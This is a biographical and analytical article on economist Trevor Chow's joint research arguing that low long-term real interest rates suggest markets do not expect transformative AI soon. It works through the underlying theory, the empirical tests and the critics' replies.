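# Trevor Chow: career and writing on AI and financial markets

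## Chow's education, early writing and professional path

Trevor Chow is an economics writer from Hong Kong, best known for joint work on what financial markets imply about the future of artificial intelligence. In 2023 Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be high if markets expected transformative AI soon, and pointed out that those rates were low.

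A real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. If a bond pays 5% a year and investors expect prices to rise by 3%, the real rate is about 2%. Governments also sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields approximate real interest rates without requiring an estimate of expected inflation. Consumption smoothing is people's preference for spreading their spending over time. The Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, relates the real interest rate (r) to impatience and mortality risk (together ρ), expected growth (g), and how strongly people want to smooth their consumption (σ). The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the claim that market prices already reflect the available information.

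*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed this definition in 2016. The term is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that performs at or above human level on all tasks, because a technology could remake the economy without matching every human ability. The paper divides transformative AI into aligned AI, which raises world growth above 30% a year, about ten times the normal rate, and unaligned AI, which causes human extinction.

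The paper defines aligned and unaligned AI by their outcomes, whereas most writers on AI call a system aligned when its goals match human values, whatever it does to the economy. Under the paper's definitions, an AI that raised world growth to 10% a year, or one that took power from people without killing them, would be neither aligned nor unaligned. The paper describes its growth threshold as a rough approximation.

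AI timelines are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. The paper's leading example is the work of researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared trends in computing power with estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. Cotra's median date was 2050 in the original 2020 version and 2040 in a 2022 update.

### Cambridge and a grant in 2021

The earliest dated record of Chow's career is from March 2021, when the economist Tyler Cowen announced nine new winners of his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. The announcement, *Emergent Ventures winners, 13th cohort*, appeared on Marginal Revolution, the blog to which Cowen contributes. Its one-line entry for Chow describes a winner from Hong Kong, "now at Cambridge studying economics and monetary policy".

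That line gives Chow's place of study and subject, but no degree, college, or year of entry or graduation. Several other winners had a stated project, such as tools for computational biology or a podcast on China in the Caribbean, and others received money for general career development. Chow's entry lists neither a project nor a sum, so the purpose of the grant is unknown.

The entry also links to a blog, so Chow was already writing in public as a student. It is unclear whether the blog covered "monetary policy", because those words in the announcement describe Chow's studies. The blog is the only writing in the dated record credited to Chow alone. Every later piece has three authors, so no single passage should be read as Chow's personal opinion.

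### The collaboration and the post of January 2023

Public records do not establish how Chow, Halperin and Mazlish came to work together. The best clue is an acknowledgement in which they thanked the participants at "ETGP 2022" for conversations or comments on drafts. This was "Topics in Economic Theory and Global Prioritization", a summer course held in Oxford from 20 August to 2 September 2022. *ETGP 2022*, the organiser's account, describes it as a rigorous introduction to selected topics in economic theory. At least one of the three had therefore discussed the idea with people from the course by the end of that year, but the acknowledgement does not show that the three met there or that Chow attended.

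Halperin had another tie to the same field through a Forethought Foundation fellowship. The foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists Halperin in the 2022 cohort as a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with interests in monetary economics and long-run growth. Chow had been studying monetary policy a year earlier, so a shared interest may have brought them together, though that is a guess.

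The first version of the argument was *AGI and the EMH*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. One online collection of quotations credits the essay to Halperin, Mazlish and Chow and dates it 10 January 2023. Chow also put it on a personal Substack newsletter. In that copy, the three mention that they had cross-posted it to the forum and to LessWrong, another discussion site where AI risk is a long-standing subject. The essay quotes interest rates from the end of 2022, so they must have been revising it within a fortnight of publication.

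In the essay, Chow and colleagues interpret low real interest rates in two ways. Markets may be right, in which case transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years. Or markets may be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can profit by betting that real rates will rise, and philanthropists can borrow cheaply and spend the money immediately. Chow and colleagues leaned towards the first interpretation. They claimed no special technical insight into AI and described their argument as one model among several that a forecaster should weigh.

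The essay's full title, which says that markets "are not expecting aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years", is stronger than its conclusion. The conclusion is that markets seem to strongly reject timelines of less than ten years, and do not seem to place particularly high odds on transformative AI even 30 to 50 years out.

The essay had three companion pieces, which make up most of Chow's other documented writing. In *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, dated 10 January 2023 like the essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) answered readers who found it odd to look at real interest rates when newspapers mostly report on shares. Another piece discussed what Cowen calls his Third Law, the half-joking rule that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong". They attributed the problem mainly to poor measurement of expected inflation, along with some common conceptual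 errors. In the last piece, they reviewed research on asset prices under existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity, and reported finding almost no empirical studies of how such a risk affects real rates.

Cowen, a well-known economist, promoted the essay early. Marginal Revolution's *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?* (2023) reproduced its opening summary that same month. In that post, Cowen called the three authors "favorite thinkers of mine" and welcomed the piece on the Third Law. He already had a connection to Chow, whom his programme had funded two years before, and the authors later thanked him for conversations about the paper.

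Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, has a copy of *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, on its website. The copy may well come from the AI Worldviews Contest, an essay competition the organisation ran in 2023, but it does not prove that the paper won a prize. Any mention of a prize in a biographical note on Chow should be based on the contest's own list of winners.

### From forum post to paper

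The authors acknowledged that the first version was a blog post, not a journal article, and that they had run no formal statistical tests. They closed with a list of work they hoped to do or see others do, including estimates that would isolate the effect of growth on real interest rates from other influences, and models that relax the simplest assumptions about how people save.

The paper of 1 November 2023 addressed both requests. The post had relied on a single textbook equation, while the paper covered three families of models: one with a single representative household, one in which people cannot insure against every risk, and one with overlapping generations. To get closer to cause and effect, Chow and colleagues used surveys of long-term growth forecasts, as well as shocks to growth expectations that they derived from patents. They also used professional inflation forecasts for 89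 countries, which let them calculate real interest rates in places without inflation-linked bonds. In the post, they had used a cruder comparison of interest rates and growth in 39 countries, with neither adjusted for inflation, and had rated it as much weaker evidence.

The purpose also changed between the post and the paper. Much of the post is practical. It names funds that a private investor could use to bet against US government bonds, and estimates that $1 trillion could be at stake in that market if prices are wrong. The paper's outline has no section on trading, and its abstract ends by recommending monitoring real interest rates to forecast AI timelines. When the authors added a link to the paper at the top of the forum post, they described it as having "some different emphasis and some new empirical evidence".

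They marked the November text "Preliminary" and later revised it. By January 2025 its title was "Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates", and Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) discussed it under that title. The new title refers to real interest rates, the one price on which the argument depends. "Asset pricing", in the old title, had also covered shares, land and commodities, and Chow and his co-authors had found shares in particular hard to interpret. The exact date of the change is uncertain, but *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025) cites the work as "Chow et al. (2024)", which suggests that a revised version was circulating in 2024.

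That form of citation names only Chow and leaves out the other two authors, but it is not evidence that Chow led the project. Both the post and the paper list the authors alphabetically, as is usual in economics, and neither includes a statement of who did what.

### The Stanford affiliation and the present role

Chow moved from Cambridge to Stanford at some point between March 2021 and November 2023. The main evidence is the title page of the November 2023 paper, which lists Chow at Stanford with a Stanford email address, Halperin at MIT, and Mazlish at Oxford and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI).

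The title page gives Chow's affiliation as "Stanford" but does not give Chow's role there. A university email address does not settle the question, since universities issue them to undergraduates, doctoral students, research assistants and professors. Halperin's affiliation is given simply as "MIT", and the previous year's fellowship list shows that Halperin had been a doctoral student there, not a faculty member. Chow could likewise have been studying for a degree at Stanford, but the paper gives no department, programme, entry date or qualification. The funding mentioned in the acknowledgements came from a fund at MIT and from the Institute for Humane Studies, so it does not clarify Chow's role either.

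Chow co-wrote an economics paper while affiliated with Stanford. The term "Stanford economist" would imply an academic post or at least a completed doctorate, and no dated source shows that Chow had either.

Trevor Chow is not a rare name, so records under it may belong to different people. The handle "tmychow" connects the Stanford email address, the personal website to which the paper links, the Substack newsletter and the forum account that posted the companion essay on stock prices. The 2021 grant announcement lacks the handle, but it is unlikely to be about someone else, because the name and subject of study match and Cowen knows the 2023 essay's author. A staff page or company profile with none of these connections would be poor evidence of what this Trevor Chow does now.

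Halperin's later path is easier to follow than Chow's. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had Halperin as a guest on its podcast and introduced Halperin as an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia. The conversation covered interest rates and AI timelines, and the episode page links to the joint paper. Halperin's comments are not evidence of Chow's views since the paper.

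Chow's last documented affiliation is the one on the title page dated 1 November 2023. No dated source shows whether Chow finished a degree at Stanford or what Chow's current role is.

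## The theory that expected AI would raise real interest rates

The theory starts from a household that can either spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at the real interest rate, r. Lending brings back 1 + r dollars, but the household values that future money less than money in hand. It is impatient, it might die before spending the money, and if it is richer next year, an extra dollar will matter less to it. The household shifts money between the two years until the last dollar is worth the same in both:

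u′(C₀) = β × s × E[u′(C₁)] × (1 + r)

C₀ and C₁ are the household's spending this year and next. u′(C) is marginal utility, the value of one more dollar to a household that already spends C. β is the discount for impatience, s is the chance of surviving the year, and E is an average over possible futures. Economists call this condition the Euler equation.

The Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, is the theory's simplest case. It assumes everyone knows the growth rate g in advance, and that each 1% rise in spending lowers marginal utility by σ%. With σ = 1, a household that becomes twice as rich gets half as much value from an extra dollar. A dollar due next year then loses about ρ% of its value to impatience and the risk of death, and another σg% to rising wealth. People will lend only if interest makes up for both losses.

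The essay version of the joint work uses σ as defined here, but the paper uses it for the inverse, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, so the paper's formula is r = ρ + g/σ. The paper also describes its symbol for s as the probability of death, although the equation only works if the symbol means the probability of survival.

### Why riches and extinction have the same effect

Chow and colleagues illustrate the rule with σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. The real rate is 1% + 2% = 3% if everyone expects growth of 2%, and 1% + 30% = 31% if everyone expects growth of 30%. People who expect to be 30% richer next year value a dollar received then at about 77 cents today, even before accounting for impatience. At a rate of 3%, almost everyone would therefore want to borrow rather than lend, so the rate has to rise until borrowing and lending match.

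The size of the jump depends heavily on σ. Chow and colleagues report that economists usually set the elasticity between 0.2 and 2, which means a σ between 0.5 and 5. With growth of 30%, the real rate would be 16% if σ were 0.5 and 151% if it were 5. Both are far above any rate in the authors' data.

Extinction risk raises ρ because a lower chance of survival makes future money worth less. In the essay's extreme example, a person thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and otherwise expects an unchanged income. At a real rate of 0%, this person's expected repayment on a $10 loan is only $5, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be left to repay it. Borrowing remains attractive until the rate reaches 100%, when the $20 repayment has an expected value of $10, equal to the amount borrowed. For smaller risks, each 1% annual chance of extinction adds about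 one percentage point to ρ, and therefore to the real rate.

Chow and his co-authors accept that a catastrophe with survivors may instead lower real rates, because people who fear being poor save more as a precaution. Their argument about unaligned AI therefore depends on extinction, because an AI that left most people alive but destitute would give them a reason to save.

The predicted rate also depends on the loan's maturity. If growth stayed at 2% for 20 years and then ran at 30% for ten, average growth over the 30 years would be about 11%, and the rule would put the 30-year real rate near 12%. The ten-year rate would still be 3%. Long-term rates can therefore reflect an expected boom that comes too late to affect shorter-term ones. Whether growth accelerates gradually or suddenly makes little difference, as long as people expect to be rich before the bond matures.

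### Uncertain futures

Because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, the average in the Euler equation matters. In an illustration not taken from the paper, σ = 1 and ρ = 1% as before, and there is a 10% chance of 30% growth next year and a 90% chance of 2% growth. Average growth is 4.8%, so putting the average into the Ramsey rule gives a real rate of 5.8%. The Euler equation gives a lower rate because an extra dollar is worth less in the rich future, which therefore counts for less than its 10% probability. A dollar is worth 1/1.30, or 0.77, in that future and 1/1.02, or 0.98, in the ordinary one. The weighted average is 0.959, which gives a real rate of about 5.3% after allowing for impatience.

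If the 10% chance were of extinction instead, with 2% growth otherwise, the same calculation would give a rate of about 14.5%. Over a single year, a risk of extinction therefore raises the rate much more than an equal chance of a boom.

Uncertainty can even reverse the effect of higher expected growth on real rates. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 30% growth, a 10% chance that spending falls by 20%, and an 80% chance of 2% growth. (This illustration, like the earlier one, is not from the paper or the essay.) Average growth is 2.6%, above the 2% of an ordinary year, but the real rate falls from 3% to about 2.4% because people want savings in case the bad year comes. The paper shows the same effect with a formula. When growth follows a bell-shaped distribution in logarithms, the rule gains a third term, −½σ² × Var in the essay's notation, where Var is the variance of growth. AI news that raised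 expected growth but made it much less certain could therefore lower real rates.

### The exercise with Cotra's timelines

Chow and colleagues used the Euler equation to calculate what real rates would be if investors shared a smoothed version of Ajeya Cotra's well-known 2022 forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. They assumed that the yearly chance of its arrival is 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. In their model, if it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year and a 15% chance that humanity dies out. The 15% was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy. Without transformative AI, the economy grows by 1.8% a year.

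With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's timeline, the 30-year rate is 5.9%. The authors then made the timeline longer and shorter:

| Assumed chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

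The three points can be roughly derived from Cotra's yearly chances, which imply a probability of about 37% that transformative AI has not arrived after 30 years. If money is worth almost nothing in the other 63% of cases, investors will pay only about 37% of the usual price for a dollar due in 30 years, which adds 3.3 points to the annual interest rate. The model's figure is slightly lower because people have too little time to get very rich if AI arrives late.

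When Chow and his co-authors raised the assumed chance that transformative AI would be unaligned from 0% to 100%, the 30-year real rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The difference is small because 20 years of 30% annual growth would make people about 190 times richer, so an extra dollar would be worth almost as little to them as if they had died. Over long horizons, the argument therefore hardly depends on whether AI turns out well, but this also means that nobody can tell from the real rate which outcome investors expect.

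The exercise is better at ruling out very short timelines than at measuring longer ones. Even with no AI in it, the model put the 30-year US real rate 1.2 points above the actual rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his co-authors attribute this error to the model's simplicity and ask readers to look at the differences between scenarios. But the error is as large as the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, so a low real rate fits both that forecast and a belief that transformative AI will never come. A rise of 6.5 or 13 points would be much harder to miss. Chow and his co-authors also found that adding a 20% chance of permanent stagnation by 2053 still left a rise of 2.1 points under Cotra's timeline.

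### How far the result depends on the model

Higher expected growth raises real interest rates in all three classes of model in the paper. The model with a single representative household gives the Ramsey rule. In incomplete-markets models, people save more because they can't fully insure against misfortunes such as losing a job, so the real rate is lower at every level of growth. In the benchmark version, a rise in expected growth still moves the rate by the same amount as under the Ramsey rule. In overlapping-generations models, young savers live alongside older people who spend what they saved. Population growth and the share of income that goes to capital also affect the rate in these models, but economic growth still raises it.

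Chow and colleagues also describe cases in which the prospect of aligned AI would leave real interest rates unchanged, while the prospect of extinction would still raise them. If people care only about how much they consume compared with others, a boom that raises everyone's consumption equally leaves them no more satisfied and gives them no reason to save less. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that new products could have a similar effect, because if AI keeps creating things worth buying, an extra dollar might remain valuable however rich people become.

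The theory also requires someone to foresee the change. Rates would not move if neither households nor financial markets foresaw it, but Chow and his coauthors argue that investors who did could push rates up even if households did not.

### Why share prices are harder to interpret

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish advise against looking for signs of AI in the share prices of chipmakers or of Alphabet, which owns the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Shares become worthless if AI kills everyone, so hopes of aligned AI raise their prices and fears of unaligned AI lower them, whereas both raise real rates. Even if AI goes well, its developers might not keep the profits. OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time, and a government might seize a company with such a powerful technology. The developer might also be a private company that no share index includes.

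The remaining problem is that faster growth can lower share prices. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at the interest rate r. If a dividend D grows at rate g forever, the standard formula for the price is P = D/(r − g). Replacing r with ρ + σg gives P = D/(ρ + (σ − 1)g). When σ = 1, growth has no effect on the price. When σ = 2 and ρ = 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% lowers the price by a quarter, because the higher discount rate outweighs the larger dividends.

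The companion essay and the paper both state this condition backwards. They say that growth lowers share prices when the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above one, but the algebra shows that this happens when it is below one. The paper's own example is consistent with the algebra, since it cites an estimated elasticity of 0.1 and infers that good news about growth would make share prices fall sharply. The error does not affect the main point that the direction of the effect depends on a number that economists dispute.

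One reader replied that this reasoning applies to the stock market as a whole, and that chipmakers could still rise relative to other companies. In a later comment, Chow and colleagues partly agreed. They still considered shares a poor tool for forecasting AI timelines, but accepted that shares could be a good way to make money from such forecasts.

### Long timelines or mistaken markets

Chow and his colleagues favor long AI timelines over mistaken markets as the explanation for low real rates because they trust the efficient market hypothesis. If a price is too low, people who notice can profit by buying until it is right. To show how much prices can reveal, they cite the economist Armen Alchian, who identified lithium as the secret ingredient of the hydrogen bombs tested in 1954 because lithium producers' shares had risen by 461%, while those of companies producing radioactive metals had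 not moved.

If markets are wrong, the same theory suggests betting that interest rates will rise. When they do, a bond's price falls by roughly the rise multiplied by the bond's duration, a measure in years of its sensitivity to rates. Privately held US government bonds had an average duration of about four years and a total value of about $17 trillion, so a three-percentage-point rise would lower their value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. The authors' estimate of $1 trillion at stake counts only bonds with more than ten years to run, which account for roughly half of this loss. They warn that the bet is risky because rates could fall first and force an investor to exit at a loss.

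Chow summarised the choice in a comment on the forum copy of the essay he co-wrote, adding that this was "not to speak for my other two co-authors". Chow wrote that people who believe in short timelines should save less or borrow more. If they also think other investors will notice well before transformative AI arrives, they should bet against US government bonds. If they think investors should have noticed already, they should reconsider their timelines. This is more careful than a simple choice between two explanations, because the bet depends on when other investors change their minds.

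A third possible explanation for low real rates is that investors expect transformative AI but do not respond to it as the Ramsey rule assumes. The economist Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that any test of market efficiency also tests the model that supplies the "correct" price. The essay mentions this problem, which applies to its own argument.

### Would anyone profit from the bet?

The most damaging objection is that the trade pays out too late. In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, Jakob (2023) argues that investors who expect transformative AI soon have no reason to bet on it, because when it arrives they will be dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Jakob imagines a machine that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. The money would be useless to the machine's last owner, so nobody should buy it at any earlier date unless they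 hope to resell it to someone who has not thought this through.

Such investors can only spend more themselves, and they are too few to move interest rates. Jakob puts the world's total assets at $500 trillion or more and estimates that tens of millions of people would have to cut their saving before rates moved. On this view, real rates reflect the expectations of ordinary well-off savers rather than the best-informed traders.

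Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, made a similar case in a comment on the forum post by Chow and colleagues. He argued that traders move prices early because they expect their bets to pay out later, once everyone agrees on what happened, and that this would never happen if AI killed everyone.

In a comment answering critics, the authors wrote that the objection "proves too much". They argued that every trade against a mistaken price depends on other people eventually correcting it, so the same reasoning would rule out all such trades. They asked critics to explain why AI was different. They added that some prominent investors already took the idea seriously, including the fund manager Cathie Wood, who expected AGI within 6 to 12 years.

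Jakob and Yudkowsky explain the difference by saying that with most mispriced assets, the error becomes clear while money is still useful, as it did for the owners of lithium shares. The example of Wood is also weak, since she is known for buying technology shares, whereas bond traders set long-term interest rates. A trader of interest rates at a large hedge fund told the authors that nobody in that market was discussing an AI growth boom, and that the market rarely priced in events more than one or two years ahead. On LessWrong, a reader of the essay by Chow and colleagues suggested that people who expect AI soon might remain too few to move prices.

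In the essay, Chow and his co-authors conceded that a bet on rising interest rates might never pay if AI killed everyone overnight. They argued that borrowing to spend now would make sense even then, because it does not require the market to correct itself. In practice this option is limited because, as one commenter noted, hardly any lender will offer an unsecured loan that falls due in 15 years or more.

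The gain from spending more may also be too small to change people's habits. Another LessWrong reader worked through the case of someone with $5 million to spend over 50 years, who learns that the world has a 50% chance of ending in five. At an interest rate of zero, the best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for the first five years instead of $100,000, and $91,000 a year after that. This plan cuts saving sharply, as the theory requires, but raises the person's expected utility by only about 0.5%.

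The objection matters more if AI arrives suddenly. If several years of unusual growth or visible danger came first, other investors would notice, and early bets would pay off while money still had value. Low real rates are therefore better evidence against a gradual, obvious transition than against a sudden one.

### What if only a few people get rich?

The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone shares in growth. If AI enriches only a small group, everyone else still needs to save. Chow and colleagues accept that this would weaken the effect, but give two reasons not to overstate the problem. First, wealthier people have more influence on asset prices, so the future rich's wish to spend early would outweigh other people's need to save. Second, they consider growth of 30% a year impossible without benefits across the whole economy.

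Neither reply is complete. The first works only if the future winners know who they are. If most savers see a small chance of great wealth and a larger chance of losing their jobs, they will save more, like the household that fears a bad year. The second is an assertion that could be wrong, since total output could grow very fast while most of the income went to the owners of a few companies.

The hedge-fund trader objected that rich people save a larger share of their income than others do, so a surge of wealth to the rich usually pushes interest rates down. The grouped reply by Chow and colleagues does not address this.

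### Cowen's doubt about capital

In Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?*, Tyler Cowen questions another route from AI to higher rates. In the standard view, AI makes businesses more productive, which raises the return on capital and with it the real rate. Cowen thinks that the more basic an idea is, the more widely its benefits spread, so the owners of capital receive little of the gain from truly fundamental innovations. As an example, he asks, "Was Gutenberg a billionaire?" The hedge-fund trader similarly thought that software that costs almost nothing to copy might bring growth without the heavy borrowing that pushes rates up.

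Both doubts concern the demand for capital, while the theory mainly concerns the supply of saving. If the benefits of AI reached consumers as cheap goods and services, people would still expect to be richer and so have less reason to save. Cowen's objection therefore does little to weaken the theory, and widely spread benefits would also weaken the objection about inequality. Interest rates could still rise by less, because weak demand for loans would offset some of the effect of lower saving.

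Cowen has another doubt that is harder to set aside. He expects AI to make some prices collapse while others hold steady, and some people to benefit from the cheaper goods years before others do. Inflation, and therefore the real interest rate, would then differ from person to person, but the Ramsey rule assumes a single real rate for everyone. In their grouped reply, the authors mention poor estimates of expected inflation in historical data, but they don't address this problem or Cowen's point about capital.

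## What historical data and later bond markets show

Past data can test one part of the theory, that long-term real interest rates should be higher when people expect faster growth. Chow and colleagues began with inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. They compared the real yield on a ten-year bond at the end of each year with the country's average GDP growth over the next ten years. For the US and the UK, they also compared real yields with growth over 15 and 20 years. At all three horizons, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth.

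A straight line fitted to these data can be used to forecast growth from real interest rates. The US ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the UK rate of -0.2% implied 0.7%. Each extra percentage point on the real rate goes with roughly one extra point of growth. On that line, growth of 30% would correspond to a real rate of about 28%, but no real rate in the data was above 5%, so the data can't be used to check whether the line holds that far out. Chow and his coauthors said that the forecasts took the regression "far too seriously".

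### Why the simple comparison is weak

The ten-year periods overlap. The data point for the end of 2005 measures growth from 2006 to 2015, and the next measures growth from 2007 to 2016, so they share nine years. US data from 1999 to 2022 contain 14 points but only two complete, non-overlapping decades. The four countries together have about ten such decades, which are not independent because growth is correlated across countries.

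Slow demographic trends could also produce the pattern. Over these years populations aged and grew more slowly, and people spent longer in retirement. Slower population growth directly reduces GDP growth, and saving for a longer retirement can push real rates down. So rates and growth could have fallen together even if growth expectations had no effect on rates. Chow and his co-authors acknowledged these problems but argued that growth of 30% would outweigh every other influence. That is reasonable if investors confidently expect such a boom, but less so if they only consider it possible.

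The essay's comparison of nominal interest rates with nominal growth adds little, because inflation raises both.

### Tests with growth forecasts

The November 2023 paper has a better test, because it uses the growth that forecasters expected at the time instead of the growth that followed. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, a company that surveys professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues measured real rates in two ways. For 14 countries they used inflation-linked bonds. For a larger sample, drawn from surveys covering 89 countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from ten-year nominal rates. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on the price of insurance against a government failing to repay. They then estimated this equation:

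r = α + β × E(g) + ε

E(g) is expected growth, α is a constant, and ε is everything the equation leaves out. β is how many percentage points the real rate rises when expected growth rises by one point. Under the Ramsey rule, β equals σ. The table gives their estimates of β for expected GDP growth, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds | Nominal rates minus forecast inflation |
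|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.08) | 0.19 (0.04) |
| Change between surveys | 0.99 (0.26) | 0.42 (0.12) |
| Two-year change | 0.41 (0.15) | 0.33 (0.16) |
| Five-year change | 0.40 (0.18) | 0.89 (0.22) |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate, so the interval for the 0.40 in the last row runs from about 0.05 to 0.75. Chow and his co-authors trust the regressions in changes more than those in levels, because errors in measuring inflation and default risk distort the levels. They also ran the regressions with expected consumption growth, which is closer to the theory. Over five years, those estimates were 0.63 (0.14) for inflation-linked bonds and 0.82 (0.21) for the larger sample. Every estimate was positive, and the average across the regressions in changes was 0.53.

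With a β of 0.53, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to the real rate. That is roughly half the increase in the essay's example, but it would still be obvious. If investors expected AI to add only one point to annual growth, the real rate would rise by about half a point, which other influences could easily hide. Expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in rate changes.

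The estimates also come from small changes in growth forecasts. To avoid outliers, the authors dropped cases in which forecasters changed their forecast by more than half a percentage point between surveys. They report that without this step, the signs stay the same and most results remain significant. Even so, applying the estimates to 30% growth means extrapolating far beyond the sample.

The regressions also don't establish causation. A financial crisis, for example, could lower growth forecasts and bond yields at the same time. The authors planned to address this with patents, since news of valuable inventions should raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to interest rates. The paper's introduction says that the regressions confirm the link, but the patent section contains only a sentence describing the method and the words "In progress". In that version, the abstract's claim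 that higher growth expectations "cause" higher real rates therefore rests on correlations.

The paper has since changed. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi cite a June 2026 version in the latest revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). They describe its evidence as a positive correlation between medium-term real rates and both expected and actual growth, and do not mention a patent result. They also note that earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a modest or even negative relationship.

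### Evidence from people who expect to die sooner

No comparable data exist for extinction risk, because nobody can measure how it has changed over time. Chow and colleagues instead looked at research on how people behave when their own life expectancy changes.

Two of the studies took place in Malawi. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler used differences in when and where a new AIDS therapy became available. Where the therapy raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In the other study, Alberto Ciancio and colleagues gave accurate information to people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

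The third study concerns Huntington's disease, an inherited condition that reduces life expectancy to around 60 years. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey compared people who learned at different ages that they carried the gene. Those who learned earlier were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

All three results fit the idea that people invest less in a future they may not live to see. The information experiment isolates this effect best, because it changed beliefs without changing anyone's health. The AIDS therapy also made people healthier and more able to work, which could have raised their saving by itself. The Huntington's study measures education rather than saving or lending.

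These studies support conclusions about bond yields much less directly. Someone who expects to die early may still save for their children, a reason to save that human extinction would remove. One person saving less also has no effect on a national interest rate, as the authors acknowledge. Extinction risk would raise market rates only if investors with a great deal of money believed in it and changed their behaviour. Those investors have only disputed forecasts about AI, rather than the definite result a patient gets from a genetic test.

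Cold War surveys come closer to measuring the effect of a shared risk. Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod surveyed 431 Americans in 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. The paper by Chow and colleagues reports that they saved more, apparently by mistake, since the group's earlier essay and the title of Russett and Slemrod's article both refer to lower saving. The finding is a correlation, and most people could expect someone to survive a nuclear war.

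### Bond yields since 2022

The US 30-year real yield rose from -0.4% at the start of 2022 to 1.6% at the end, when the ten-year real yield was also 1.6%. Chow and colleagues considered whether investors had started to expect transformative AI sooner. They thought it much more likely that high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy had pushed rates up, returning the 30-year yield to roughly its pre-pandemic level.

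Yields have since risen further. Onramp Bitcoin's *September 8, 2026 Weekly Market Brief* (2026) gives a 30-year US yield of 5.27% and a ten-year yield of about 4.8% in early September. These are nominal yields, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1.6% real yield of 2022. If investors expected inflation of 2% to 3%, the 30-year real yield would be roughly 2.3% to 3.3%, and the ten-year real yield 1.8% to 2.8%. Official yields on inflation-linked bonds would allow a more exact comparison.

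On that rough estimate, the 30-year real yield has risen by between 0.7 and 1.7 points since the end of 2022. In the paper's model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would produce a rise of about this size, while very short AI timelines would produce a much larger one. The size of the rise does not establish whether AI contributed to it.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested three possible causes of the rise in the natural rate of interest, r\*. This is the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances, and many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch took four daily estimates based on bond prices and added up their changes in three-day windows around each type of news.

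- Around AI model releases, the estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).
- News about government deficits accounted for about 20% of the overall rise. The authors think this is probably too high, because they counted fiscal events generously.
- Around Federal Reserve policy meetings, the estimates drifted slightly down. Before 2020, the same windows had captured almost all of the long decline in rates.

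The authors call the rise a puzzle. Their method can miss gradual causes that aren't tied to a single announcement, such as growing awareness of government debt. It also measures expected short-term rates five to ten years ahead, so it would miss an AI boom that investors expected in the 2040s. Because it excludes the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, deficits could have raised actual 30-year yields by more than the result suggests. Tight monetary policy could also be keeping current yields high without changing the natural rate.

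Borrowing to build data centres is another possible cause of higher interest rates, even if nobody expects transformative AI. A company may borrow because it expects ordinary profits from AI services, and its demand for funds still pushes rates up. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that capital spending by the five largest investors in AI data centres was $200 billion in 2024 and may approach $1 trillion by 2027. Total private investment in the US is about $5.5 trillion, but it has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because housing investment has fallen. So far, data centres seem to have mostly replaced other investment rather than added to the total.

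If consumption smoothing holds, people who expect to be rich should save less now, and the US saving rate is near a historic low. But Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that few people connect a richer economy with becoming richer themselves. McKay attributes some of the extra spending to the stock market, which rose 80% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late July 2026. He estimates that this wealth raises annual consumption by between 0.5% and 1% of GDP. Expectations about AI helped raise share prices, so they may be reducing saving indirectly, but technology shares can rally without anyone expecting economic growth of 30%.

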